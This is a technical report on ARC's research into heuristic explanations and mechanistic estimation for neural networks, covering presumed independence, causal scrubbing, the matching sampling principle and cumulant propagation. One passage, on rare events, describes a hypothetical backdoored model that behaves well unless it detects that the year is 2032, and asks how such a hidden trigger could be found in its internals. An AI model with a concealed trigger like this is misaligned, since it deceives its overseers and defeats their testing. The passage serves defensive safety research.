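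In other cases, ARC's standard is more demanding. An efficient tester without the seed of a pseudorandom function can safely treat the function's values as independent. But the seed counts as a very short argument, and an estimator that received it would have to stop presuming independence, even though nobody could have found the seed by studying the values. ARC likewise conjectures only that a suitable π *exists*, not that anyone can find it efficiently. ARC hopes to collect such arguments during a network's training, partly because someone could obfuscate the finished network so that no efficient observer would find them.

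In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues similarly contrast their approach with that of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who asked whether an algorithm's estimates could look reasonable to a broad class of observers fixed in advance. Christiano and colleagues treat each argument as an observer, and their estimator has to satisfy only the ones it is given. They hope this narrower goal will let it handle a much wider range of possible observers. However, its estimates are only as good as the arguments people supply.

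A mathematician who did a work trial of about three months at ARC had a more basic objection. ARC wanted a single formal language that would contain both logical proof and statistical estimation, but he thought it had merely put the two side by side. Simple assumptions such as independence often work well in both statistics and number theory, but he saw no reason to infer a common theory from this. The twin prime argument seemed to him a coincidental overlap between the two subjects.

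He later withdrew part of the charge, after a conversation with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson led him to take the no-coincidence principle more seriously. A circuit might always output 0 for a logical reason, such as that it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis up to some limit and the hypothesis holds for all of them. The reason might also be statistical. For example, the circuit might contain a part that behaves like a random function with a 100-bit output, and output 1 only if that part returns all zeros, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on any one input. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason, the language for stating reasons has to cover both kinds.

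He still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, either because some true statements have no proof or because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. His examples are a good argument that a complete theory of reasons would need both logic and statistics. They don't show that an algorithm can weigh a proof against a statistical argument and return one sensible number, the problem Christiano and colleagues left open in 2022.

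## The view that training builds in the dependence being assumed away

ARC presumes that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument relating them. A critic can say that such an argument is always available for a trained network. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the *loss*, the average error on some task. If correlations among the activations would help reduce the loss, training will tend to make the early layers produce them and the later layers use them.

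In a neural network, training shapes both the generator and the test, and it keeps the changes that make them work well together. People usually rely on pseudorandomness in situations where this doesn't happen. A programmer who replaces an algorithm's coin flips with a generator's output normally wrote the algorithm without that generator in mind. Cryptographers expect attackers to study their generators, but they design the generators to resist attack.

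A proof that covered every setting of the later layers' weights would still answer the critic. But the critic has reason to doubt that such a proof exists, because training searches through those settings and is likely to find one that detects the dependence.

### A network for XOR

The effect appears in a network with two hidden units. Let the inputs x1 and x2 be independent fair bits, let h1 = x1 OR x2 and h2 = x1 AND x2, and let the output be h1 − h2. The output equals x1 XOR x2, so this is the two-bit case of the parity network described earlier. Since h1 is 1 with probability 3/4 and h2 is 1 with probability 1/4, presuming they are independent gives the last column of this table.

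| h1 | h2 | Output | True probability | Probability if one presumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/16 |

Presuming independence gives the correct mean output, 1/2, but only because the mean of a difference is always the difference of the means. It gives a variance of 3/16 + 3/16 = 3/8, when the true value is 1/4. It also gives probability 1/16 to an output of −1, which is impossible because AND can't be 1 when OR is 0. A ReLU neuron in a further layer that received h2 − h1 would never be active, but we would estimate its mean activation as 1/16.

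The error in the variance grows with the number of inputs. For the parity of 100 bits, presuming that the 100 hidden units are independent gives a variance of about 2.8, while the true variance is still 1/4.

Suppose we want to estimate the network's loss, defined as the mean of (h1 − h2 − y)², where the label y is the correct answer, x1 XOR x2. The true loss is 0. If we treat h1, h2 and y as independent, h1 − h2 − y has mean 0 and variance 3/16 + 3/16 + 1/4, so we estimate the loss as 5/8. This estimate makes a perfect network look worse than one that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1/2, which has a loss of only 1/4.

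If h1, h2 and y were independent, the constant guess would be the best output, and training would push the weights on h1 and h2 towards 0. The weights 1 and −1 are useful only because of the correlations. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weight on h1 in proportion to the mean of (y − output) × h1. This mean depends on E[h1h2] and E[h1y], the kind of averages that the presumption of independence replaces with products of means.

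### Shuffling the activations

The same argument applies to any network, with the loss used as a test. Cut the network after some layer, and let X be the activations at the cut and Y the label. Let D(x, y) be the loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, when the later layers receive activations x and the correct label is y. The mean of D on real samples is the network's ordinary loss, L.

Now shuffle the activations across inputs, so that each one comes from a separate random input and the label comes from yet another. The result is a sample from the product of the marginals. Call the mean of D on such samples L*. Then

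|L* − L| = |E[D(X*, Y*)] − E[D(X, Y)]|,

which is by definition the advantage of D. If shuffling raises the loss by δ, the activations and label can't pass for independent, with any error smaller than δ, to a class that contains D. So if a network performs well and shuffling destroys its performance, its activations and label are not independent in the sense that matters for estimating its loss. This conclusion needs no assumption about hard problems, and anyone who can run the network can measure the two losses.

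In the XOR network, the squared error can be as large as 4, so the rise of 5/8 corresponds to an advantage of 5/32. Counting the network's wrong answers is a better test. The network makes none on real samples but is wrong with probability 17/32 after shuffling. This advantage of 17/32 equals the statistical distance between the two distributions, so no test, however much computation it uses, is better at detecting the dependence that a presumption of independence ignores.

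However, most of the rise in loss comes from separating the activations from the label. If we keep h1 and h2 together and shuffle only the labels, the loss rises to 1/2. Shuffling the labels would raise the loss in any network whose answers are related to the correct ones, so this part of the rise doesn't show that the activations depend on each other. Only the remaining rise, from 1/2 to 5/8, comes from separating h1 from h2.

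A fairer check is to shuffle h1 and h2 separately, but only among inputs with the same label. When the label is 1, nothing changes, because the inputs 01 and 10 both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. When the label is 0, the inputs 00 and 11 give two zeros or two ones, and half the time shuffling produces a squared error of 1. The overall loss is then 1/4, so the two hidden units depend on each other even when we know the label.

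### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses a selective version of this shuffling to test explanations of how networks work. It starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what each part represents. It then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this makes no difference. In an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the hypothesis is that a node detects whether the input is even, so its activation on one even input can be replaced with its activation on any other. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same.

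Researchers used to set an activation to zero or to its mean. Redwood objects that this gives later layers values they may never normally receive, and removes variation they may rely on. Resampling keeps each activation's own distribution and removes only its connection to the current input.

Redwood scores a hypothesis by the share of the loss it recovers. A score of 100 per cent means the loss is unchanged, and 0 per cent means it is as high as when the labels are shuffled against the outputs. For the XOR network, these losses are 0 and 1/2 respectively.

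| Links that resampling preserves | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 keep their OR and AND values for the current input | 0 | 100% |
| h1 and h2 each come from an input with the right label | 1/4 | 50% |
| h1 and h2 come from the same random input | 1/2 | 0% |
| None | 5/8 | −25% |

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* considers resampling every unimportant node separately, which is close to presuming full independence. It rejects this as a default partly because one would immediately have to specify which nodes to sample together to keep the loss from becoming very high. It also points out that the result would depend on how one writes the network down. The XOR network shows this too. If we describe its hidden layer by h1 − h2 and h2 instead of h1 and h2, the output is just h1 − h2, and presuming independence gives its distribution exactly.

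Redwood tried the method on three claims about how a small transformer classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two pairs of the claims recovered 88 and 84 per cent of the loss, but all three together recovered only 72 per cent, because more specific claims permit more replacements. The missing 28 per cent is again an advantage. It measures how well the network and its loss distinguish real activations from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent, relative to the effect of shuffling the labels.

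A second experiment concerned *induction heads*, components of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. The natural hypothesis about how they worked in a two-layer model recovered only 35 per cent. Redwood raised this to 86 per cent by revising the hypothesis so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information by additional routes. Most of the improvement therefore came from including dependence that the simpler hypothesis had left out.

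It is unclear how bad a score of 72 per cent is. One author later regretted having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. An author also wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. These results come from two very small models, but they suggest that even such small networks rely on correlations well beyond those a careful researcher would list.

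A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. Redwood warns that resampling two correlated terms separately can make a hypothesis look *more* accurate. Suppose two error terms each have variance 1 and are always equal. Their sum has variance 4, but only 2 after separate resampling, so the loss may fall. A fall in loss is also evidence of dependence, but it could cancel a rise elsewhere and leave the total loss unchanged. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses another weakness, which Scheurer and colleagues found in 2023. Two interpretations with the same input-output behaviour can both get a perfect score even if they give conflicting accounts of what happens inside the network.

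Later researchers have also had to deal with the amount of computation causal scrubbing requires. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that the method intervenes on every connection in the network. Each path from input to output may need its own resampled input, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm that searches for hypotheses automatically, but to limit computation, it considers only whether each path matters, not what information the path carries.

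### Independence given a description

Shuffling can refute the claim that a trained network's activations are unconditionally independent. But it leaves open whether they are independent given a description of what the network has learned, which is the claim ARC needs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that ARC assumes a lack of structure by default because it is so hard to prove that structure is absent.

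In the XOR network, h2 is 1 only when h1 is also 1. This fact is enough to correct the variance, because it implies that E[h1h2] equals E[h2], which is 1/4 instead of the presumed 3/16. A fuller description is that both units depend only on the number of ones in the input. h1 is 1 when there is at least one, and h2 is 1 when there are at least two. If we resample h1, h2 and y separately among inputs with the same number of ones, the loss remains 0. For the parity of 100 bits, a similar description replaces a list of 4,950 correlations between pairs of hidden units.

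Causal scrubbing is a way of presuming independence given a description. The appendix proves that the resampled inputs have the most random (maximum-entropy) joint distribution compatible with the hypothesis. If the hypothesis specifies only the distribution of each variable, this joint distribution is the product of the marginals. A richer hypothesis preserves the relations it specifies and leaves everything else as independent as those relations allow. Redwood says that ARC's work strongly influenced the method, and like ARC, it treats an explanation as something that later arguments can overturn.

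This reply could become empty. Every activation is a fixed number given the whole input, so any network's activations are trivially independent given a complete enough description. ARC therefore limits the description's length to a constant multiple of the number of weights. In the "train and explain" version of its goal, an explaining algorithm tracks training and builds the description in parallel, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time.

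ARC is trying this on the two-layer networks mentioned earlier, in which only the second layer is trained. It approximates the trained network, up to its last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs, and supplies the coefficients as the description. It believes an algorithm can learn these coefficients alongside the weights. The estimate is an infinite sum computed from the coefficients. In 2025, ARC reported that it could approximate this sum only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

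Nobody knows how to find such descriptions for networks in general. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls the search for sufficiently specific explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to think it feasible.

The critic's argument also applies to whatever the description leaves out. For a neuron that represents several features at once, the appendix splits the output into the meaningful parts and an error term, and resamples the error from other inputs. According to the appendix, this works only if the error is unstructured. If another part of the network does something correlated with the error that makes the error less harmful, the description has to include that as well. Training would favour such compensation whenever it lowered the loss.

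## Whether pseudorandom sampling already does the job of an explanation

Anything that a description of a network leaves out can distort an estimate based on that description. Complexity theory offers a way to estimate a network's average output without describing the network, which is to feed it inputs from a pseudorandom generator. This is possible even though we can't arrange for the activations inside a trained network to come from such a generator.

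### Running a circuit on every seed

Let C be a circuit with s gates that takes n random bits and returns 0 or 1, and suppose we want its mean output. Let G be a generator that stretches k bits to n bits and fools every circuit of size s with error ε. We run C on G's output for each of the 2ᵏ seeds, as when removing randomness from an algorithm, but we average the results instead of taking the majority. This gives the exact mean of C on G's output. Since G fools C, this average is within ε of C's mean on truly random inputs.

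Trying every seed takes 2ᵏ runs of G and C. If some problem in E requires exponentially large circuits, as Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem assumes, then k can be a constant multiple of log(s/ε), which makes the number of runs polynomial in s and 1/ε. This is usually far fewer than the 2ⁿ runs needed to try every input, but it can still be a lot. If the constant were 3, a circuit with 1,000 gates and an ε of 0.1 would take 10¹² runs, whereas a hundred random inputs would typically give an error of 0.05 or less. Even the best generator needs about as many seeds as C has gates, because otherwise a circuit of that size could store a table of G's outputs and use it to recognise them.

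The method never presumes that quantities inside C are independent. For the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), it returns 1/8 to within ε without using the fact that both inner gates share the input x2, so it doesn't explain why the mean is 1/8 and not 1/16. The guarantee is also additive, so it has the weakness on rare events described earlier.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants its estimators to do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time, and ARC calls its conjecture that they can the *matching sampling principle*. The network M has parameters θ and takes two strings of random bits, a context c and an input x. The estimator A receives c and has to estimate the mean output over x. The conjecture is:

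> For every architecture M there is an estimator A, and for every θ there is an advice string π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:
>
> 1. A(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M) / ε²).
> 2. E_c[(A(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
> 3. A is mechanistic.

The time limit allows about 1/ε² forward passes (runs of the network on one input). The error bound is the mean squared error of a sampler that averages the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs. For example, if in every context the network returns 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, its variance is 1/4. An ε of 0.01 then allows about 10,000 forward passes and a typical error of 0.005.

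ARC's first attempt at the principle had no contexts, so π could contain the answer. With 100-bit contexts there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, one for each context, which is too many to list in π. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and advice written beforehand couldn't explain every program.

### Advice that lists sample points

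Contexts prevent π from containing the answers, but π can still specify where to sample. For ordinary dense networks, advice can easily satisfy the time limit and the error bound without describing anything about the network.

The proof uses the pairwise independent points from the start of this report. We treat the n-bit inputs as elements of a finite field, pick s₀ and s₁ at random, and run the network on the m points s₀ + s₁α, for m fixed values of α. In any context c, the average of the m outputs has mean squared error Var_x M(c, x)/m, the same as with fully independent points. Averaged over contexts and over the random choice of s₀ and s₁, the error is E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]/m, so some particular choice of s₀ and s₁ has an error no larger than this. If π contains that choice and m is 1/ε², the estimator meets the error bound within the time limit.

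The pair s₀ and s₁ takes 2n bits. ARC wants one π that works for every ε, so π can hold a separate pair for each power of two m from 1 to 2ⁿ, which takes about 2n² bits. Rounding m up to the next power of two at most doubles the running time. If ε is so small that 1/ε² exceeds 2ⁿ, the estimator has time to try every input. A single dense layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, so this π is within ARC's length limit.

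The argument doesn't need a hard problem or a powerful generator. It also covers the "train and explain" version of the principle, in which ARC averages the error over training runs. A single list of pairs is good enough on average across those runs, so the explaining algorithm can print the same list every time without inspecting the network.

So for these networks, the principle is a substantial conjecture only because A must be mechanistic. The requirement also matters for ARC's hope of formally defining an explanation. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) suggested that the principle could provide such a definition, with an explanation being advice that lets an algorithm make good deductive estimates. Without the word "deductive", a list of lucky sample points would count as an explanation of the network.

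### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator derives the mean from the network's structure, which gives the reason for it, whereas sampling is only evidence that there is some reason. ARC offers a rule of thumb, which it admits is not entirely correct, that an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids all random and pseudorandom sampling. This rule excludes running a circuit on every seed and listing sample points.

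ARC illustrates the difference with a network whose mean output is 0 according to a simple argument that presumes independence. When run on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, the network returns 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the mean as 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only those 100 inputs and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the rest. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

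A critic will object that this answer disregards strong evidence from sampling. Suppose each output of the network is 0 or 1, and the network returns 1 on all 100 randomly chosen inputs. If the true mean were 0.9 or less, the chance of this result would be below 1 in 30,000, but the mechanistic estimator does not take it into account. ARC replies that if the network really does always return 1, a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimator can answer 1 once it has the explanation.

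Winer's later account for the Alignment Research Center is more permissive about randomness. It allows an estimator to examine randomly chosen parts of a system, as his estimator for the Liouville function can, but never to extrapolate from the behaviour examined to the rest. The ban applies to every object inside the network as well as to the network's outputs. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator can't use that as evidence that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a mechanistically calculated model of an earlier layer's activations.

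An estimator that evaluates the Liouville function at random points looks suspect under the rule of thumb. It is acceptable under Winer's account because it divides by 2³⁰ rather than by the number of points. Running a circuit on every seed seems to fail both tests, since it uses 2ᵏ inputs to represent all 2ⁿ.

But a defender of generators can reply that this is a deduction, not an assumption. If G fools circuits of size s, then the average over seeds is within ε of the true mean. The deduction uses C's size, which is a fact about its structure, and a conjecture about hard problems. ARC's own estimators also depend on unproved presumptions.

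One of ARC's examples makes it harder to distinguish pseudorandom sampling from mechanistic estimation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, only the first 10 affect its output, and it returns 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49 per cent from 50 per cent. If π specifies which bits matter, a mechanistic estimator can run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. It must also fill the other 90 bits with something, such as zeros. If it uses zeros, it performs the same computation as running the circuit on every output of a generator that takes a 10-bit seed and adds 90 zeros, which is a very bad generator but fools this particular circuit perfectly.

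The two differ in their justification. In ARC's example, we know that the other 90 bits have no effect. With a general-purpose generator, we know only that C is too small to distinguish pseudorandom inputs from random ones. Both are reasons to trust the average, but only the fact about the 90 bits helps explain why C's output depends on its input as it does. ARC's phrase about finding the reason for the mean therefore excludes generators more clearly than Winer's ban on extrapolation does.

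According to Hilton, ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but can't yet state a definition that outsiders could check. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of personal notes on ARC's problem, describes the intuitive meaning of "mechanistic" as "feels pretty different from sampling". A conjecture that uses a word without a checkable definition can guide research, but a clever sampler can't refute it, because ARC can always reply that the sampler isn't mechanistic.

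### The no-coincidence conjecture that sampling defeated

ARC had already encountered the problem of sampling when it tried to formalise the no-coincidence principle. The first version of its conjecture concerned ordinary circuits that take n bits and return a single bit. ARC conjectured that some polynomial-time verifier V could accept every circuit that always outputs 1, given suitable advice, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice would make V accept. If a random circuit behaved like a random function, it would output 1 on all 2ⁿ inputs with probability 2^(−2ⁿ), so a circuit that did so would seem to need an explanation.

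As the Alignment Research Center recognised, V can meet these conditions by running the circuit on a few random or pseudorandom inputs and accepting if it outputs 1 every time. Seven inputs are enough, because a circuit that always outputs 1 is certain to pass, while a random function passes with probability 1/128, which is less than 1 per cent. V needs no advice, and the test does not show why a circuit outputs 1. V will also accept a circuit that outputs 0 only on a single untested input, but the conjecture allowed this because such circuits are rare.

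Another flaw in the conjecture was that random circuits often don't behave like random functions. In some natural models, most deep circuits output the same bit on every input, so it is no coincidence when a circuit always outputs 1.

ARC next considered circuits that take 2n bits and return n bits, and asked whether they ever return all zeros. A random function would do so on about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs, so a circuit that never did would be very surprising. But each input has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving all zeros. For n = 100, a verifier that tried a million inputs would have about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding an example, so sampling couldn't distinguish a surprising circuit from a typical one. This version still had the problem with random circuits, which led ARC to the reversible circuits of its final conjecture. ARC concedes that some clever sampling-based verifier might make that conjecture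 trivial too, and says it would then revise the statement.

These revisions exclude sampling better than the word "mechanistic" does. ARC changed the problem to one that sampling can't solve, so anyone can check whether a proposed verifier succeeds, whatever method it uses. The matching sampling principle compares an estimator with sampling on problems that sampling can solve, so it needs a separate rule against using sampling.

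### What ARC gains by demanding mechanism

A reader of ARC's progress report suggested replacing "random sampling" with "simple Monte Carlo", which means plain averaging of random samples. More sophisticated sampling methods exist, such as *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event of interest is more common and then reweights the results to correct for this.

An ARC researcher replied that mechanistic estimators should beat those methods too, since they can use whatever structure the methods exploit. The researcher argued that any unbiased sampling method can be turned into a new architecture that runs the method, using the input bits as its coin flips. This architecture has the same mean output as the original network. Applying the matching sampling principle to it with ε = 1 gives a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampling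 method and has a squared error no larger than that method's variance. The researcher said this argument is not perfectly tight, because the principle may supply a different estimator for each architecture. The argument also doesn't cover running a circuit on every seed, which has no variance but can be biased by up to ε.

The reader agreed that removing randomness is often worthwhile, but thought that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not one samples. This seems right for ordinary averages. If we only want to know how often a network answers correctly, and a list of sample points gives an accurate enough estimate quickly enough, an explanation adds nothing to the estimate. A mechanistic estimate can also be poor. *AlgZoo*, from ARC, gives the example of a model that must choose between ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent, which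 is mechanistic but very crude.

When ARC announced a contest to estimate the mean outputs of random networks, it allowed any method and wrote that one should ultimately use whichever performs best, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic methods for a separate prize but also allow clever sampling methods based on interesting structural observations. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a summary on the contest forum, the best published entries in the first phase ran the networks on carefully designed sets of inputs.

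ARC has a stronger case when the behaviour is rare or deliberately hidden. Hilton describes a model that checks for signs that the year is 2032, behaves well if it finds none, and does something completely different if it finds them. To catch this by testing, we would have to forge documents that pass as evidence that it is 2032, and an intelligent model might detect inconsistencies in them. With access to the model's internals, we might instead find the branch that checks the date.

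Hilton suggests randomising the details we can't forge convincingly, such as the name of the president, so that a few of the resulting documents might pass the model's checks. An estimator could then identify three neurons that each check one detail and would together trigger the bad behaviour. It could assign this behaviour a small probability even if nobody could write a document that activates all three, and training could reduce that probability.

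A pseudorandom generator can't be relied on to estimate the probability of a rare event, because its error is additive. If the trigger is one particular setting of 100 input bits, with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, the generator may never produce it, and we would then estimate the probability as 0. Importance sampling may do better if gradients lead it towards the trigger. In ARC's experiments on transformers with one to four layers, it estimated the probabilities of rare outputs more accurately than methods based on the model's internals. But gradients may not help if the trigger works like a cryptographic hash, so that it is easy to check whether an input is the trigger but hard to find one that is. Wu and colleagues report that in random networks, which have no trigger to find, their mechanistic estimator's advantage over plain sampling grows as events become rarer.

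However, the matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare events. If an event has probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about ε²p. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the bound whenever p is below about ε². With a budget of a million forward passes, it could therefore return 0 for every event rarer than one in a million, including the 2032 trigger. ARC hopes that an estimator which is mechanistic and matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This benefit is supposed to justify requiring the estimator to be mechanistic, but the formal conditions don't guarantee it.

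ARC could require an error that is small compared with p, using far fewer than 1/p forward passes. If the trigger varied with the context, a fixed list of sample points would almost always miss it, so this requirement would exclude such lists without using the word "mechanistic". But no estimator could meet it for every network. If a network's outputs follow no pattern and only a few inputs cause a catastrophe, there is no structure for advice to describe, and the estimator can do little except try the inputs one by one.

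## What random and trained networks show about independence

We can test whether near-independence survives training by comparing networks with random weights to trained ones. Researchers can now estimate the average output of wide random networks very efficiently. We can use the reasons their method works to predict where it will probably fail after training.

### Following dependence through the layers

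In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed how to estimate the mean output of a wide random MLP without running any inputs through it. Their algorithm, *cumulant propagation*, takes the weights of one particular network and approximates the cumulants of its activations layer by layer, up to a chosen order K. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, where n is the width.

With K = 2, the algorithm tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair:

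1. The inputs are independent Gaussians, so it starts with means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns the list of means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At the activation function, it treats the weighted sums as jointly Gaussian, which gives exact formulas for each neuron's new mean and variance. For two different neurons, it multiplies their covariance by the average slope of the activation function at each.
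4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer and returns the means after the last matrix.

For example, in a network of width 256, two neurons in the first layer typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 1/16. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so its average slope is 1/2 if the sum has mean 0. Step 3 therefore divides the covariance by four. For two Gaussian sums with a correlation of 1/16, the exact covariance after the ReLU is about 2 per cent larger than the result of step 3.

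The algorithm leaves out only dependence of order higher than K, so it doesn't presume that the neurons are independent. At width 256, it calculates the covariances between all 32,640 pairs of neurons. With K = 3 it also covers about 2.8 million groups of three, and with K = 4 about 175 million groups of four.

One has to choose carefully which dependence to leave out. The covariance between different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once separately, and for odd K they also track one number that summarises part of the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width grew, and the method stopped being competitive with sampling.

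### What plain independence achieves

With K = 1, the algorithm tracks only the mean of each neuron and the average variance of the layer, and treats different neurons as uncorrelated. This is very close to presuming independence at every layer. It takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, and its mean squared error is of order 1/n. Sampling would need a number of runs proportional to n to reach the same error.

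The variance of a neuron in the next layer includes a term wᵢwⱼCov(i, j) for every pair of activations i and j, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the neuron's weights on them. There are about n² of these terms. The weights and covariances are each of order 1/√n, so a typical term is of order 1/n^1.5. Since the weights are random, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of order n × 1/n^1.5 = 1/√n. Ignoring the covariances therefore makes the neuron's variance and mean activation wrong by something like 1/√n, or 6 per cent at width 256.

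The activations of a wide random layer fool a test that consists of a neuron with fresh random weights, up to an error of order 1/√n. Reducing the error further requires calculating some of the dependence. According to Wu and colleagues, the algorithm's mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ, so each additional order of cumulants reduces it by a factor of about n.

### Matching sampling, then beating it

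The paper's first theorem is that cumulant propagation can match sampling when the depth is fixed and the activation functions are polynomial. Both methods reach a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n.

The two running times agree because both reach about nᴷ⁺¹ steps at the same ε. The algorithm needs the table of order-K cumulants as soon as ε² falls below 1/nᴷ⁻¹. This table has nᴷ entries, and multiplying it by a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ steps. At the same ε, a sampler needs nᴷ⁻¹ runs of about n² steps each, which is also about nᴷ⁺¹ steps in total.

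The second theorem improves on this by storing the table in a compressed form that is smaller by a factor of the width n. The compression helps only from K = 3 onwards, so the theorem requires ε² to be O(1/n²). The algorithm then takes time O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n. Both theorems average the error over the choice of random weights, so they don't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

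Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, which the theorems don't cover, and used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true means. With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the algorithm outperformed sampling at computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The advantage was generally smaller when they measured running time, partly because some steps of their implementation are inefficient.

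Depth makes the estimates worse. With 8 hidden layers at width 256, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, and their measurements roughly agree. If they are right, tripling the depth would multiply the error at K = 3 by 27, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Narrow networks also cause problems, because the argument that high-order cumulants are small depends on a large n. At low widths, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a method of this kind can match sampling for very deep or narrow networks, even with random weights.

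### Rare events in random networks

To produce rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm, with K = 3, about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than always estimating 0 for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700, below which it did no better than always estimating 0.

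One of those alternatives measured the mean and variance of each weighted sum by sampling, then presumed the sum was Gaussian. It did worse, and most of its error came from ignoring cumulants of order three and above. The threshold test can therefore distinguish the real distribution from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, even in a random network.

These results are encouraging for ARC, but a probability of two in a million is still far larger than the 10⁻¹⁸ of its catastrophe detector.

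### Weights that training could choose

The cancellation that makes independence a good approximation depends on the next layer's weights being unrelated to the correlations between neurons. Suppose the first layer is random, with as many neurons as inputs, and we can choose any weights for one neuron in the second layer as long as their squares add up to a fixed total. A standard result on random matrices implies that, in a wide network, the best choice makes the variance of the neuron's weighted sum about 3.2 times what we would calculate by presuming independence. If the neuron fires when this sum is at least three of the calculated standard deviations above its mean, it would fire almost 5 per cent of the time, rather than the 0.13 per cent we would expect.

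So the same activations can behave as if they were independent when they feed into a randomly chosen neuron, but not when they feed into a deliberately chosen one. Training doesn't necessarily produce the worst case, but it does select weights by their effect on the loss.

Theorists met a similar difficulty when studying gradients in random networks. Computing a gradient means working backwards through the network, multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix used in the forward pass. The *gradient independence assumption* treats these transposes as new random matrices, independent of the activations. This is false, since they contain the same numbers as the forward matrices, but it greatly simplifies the calculation.

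A single ReLU layer shows when the assumption is safe. The layer receives a list of numbers h, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the layer's activations. When every number in h grows by 1 per cent, so does the output, so the slope of the output in the direction of h equals the output itself. If the output weights are random with mean zero, the output is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the assumption gives a slope of the right typical size. But if the output is the average of the activations, it is always positive. In a wide layer, the output and its slope are both about 0.4σ, where σ is the typical size of the weighted sums that enter the ReLU. Calculating the slope with a fresh matrix in place of the real one would give a value close to 0.

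Greg Yang, who developed a general theory of infinitely wide networks, showed that the assumption gives the correct limits if the output weights have mean zero, are drawn independently of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. Otherwise the assumption may fail, as it does with the plain average. A network meets this condition at the start of training, but the first step of gradient descent adds to each output weight a multiple of the activation it receives, averaged over the training examples, which makes the output weights depend on the earlier layers.

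Theorists have also presumed independence across all the weights that training might reach. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and her colleagues wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output. If every neuron on a path is active, the path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. Otherwise it contributes nothing. Among other simplifications, they presumed that whether a path is active is independent of its input. These simplifications made the loss resemble the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of disordered magnets, and suggested that in large networks most local minima are nearly as good as the best one.

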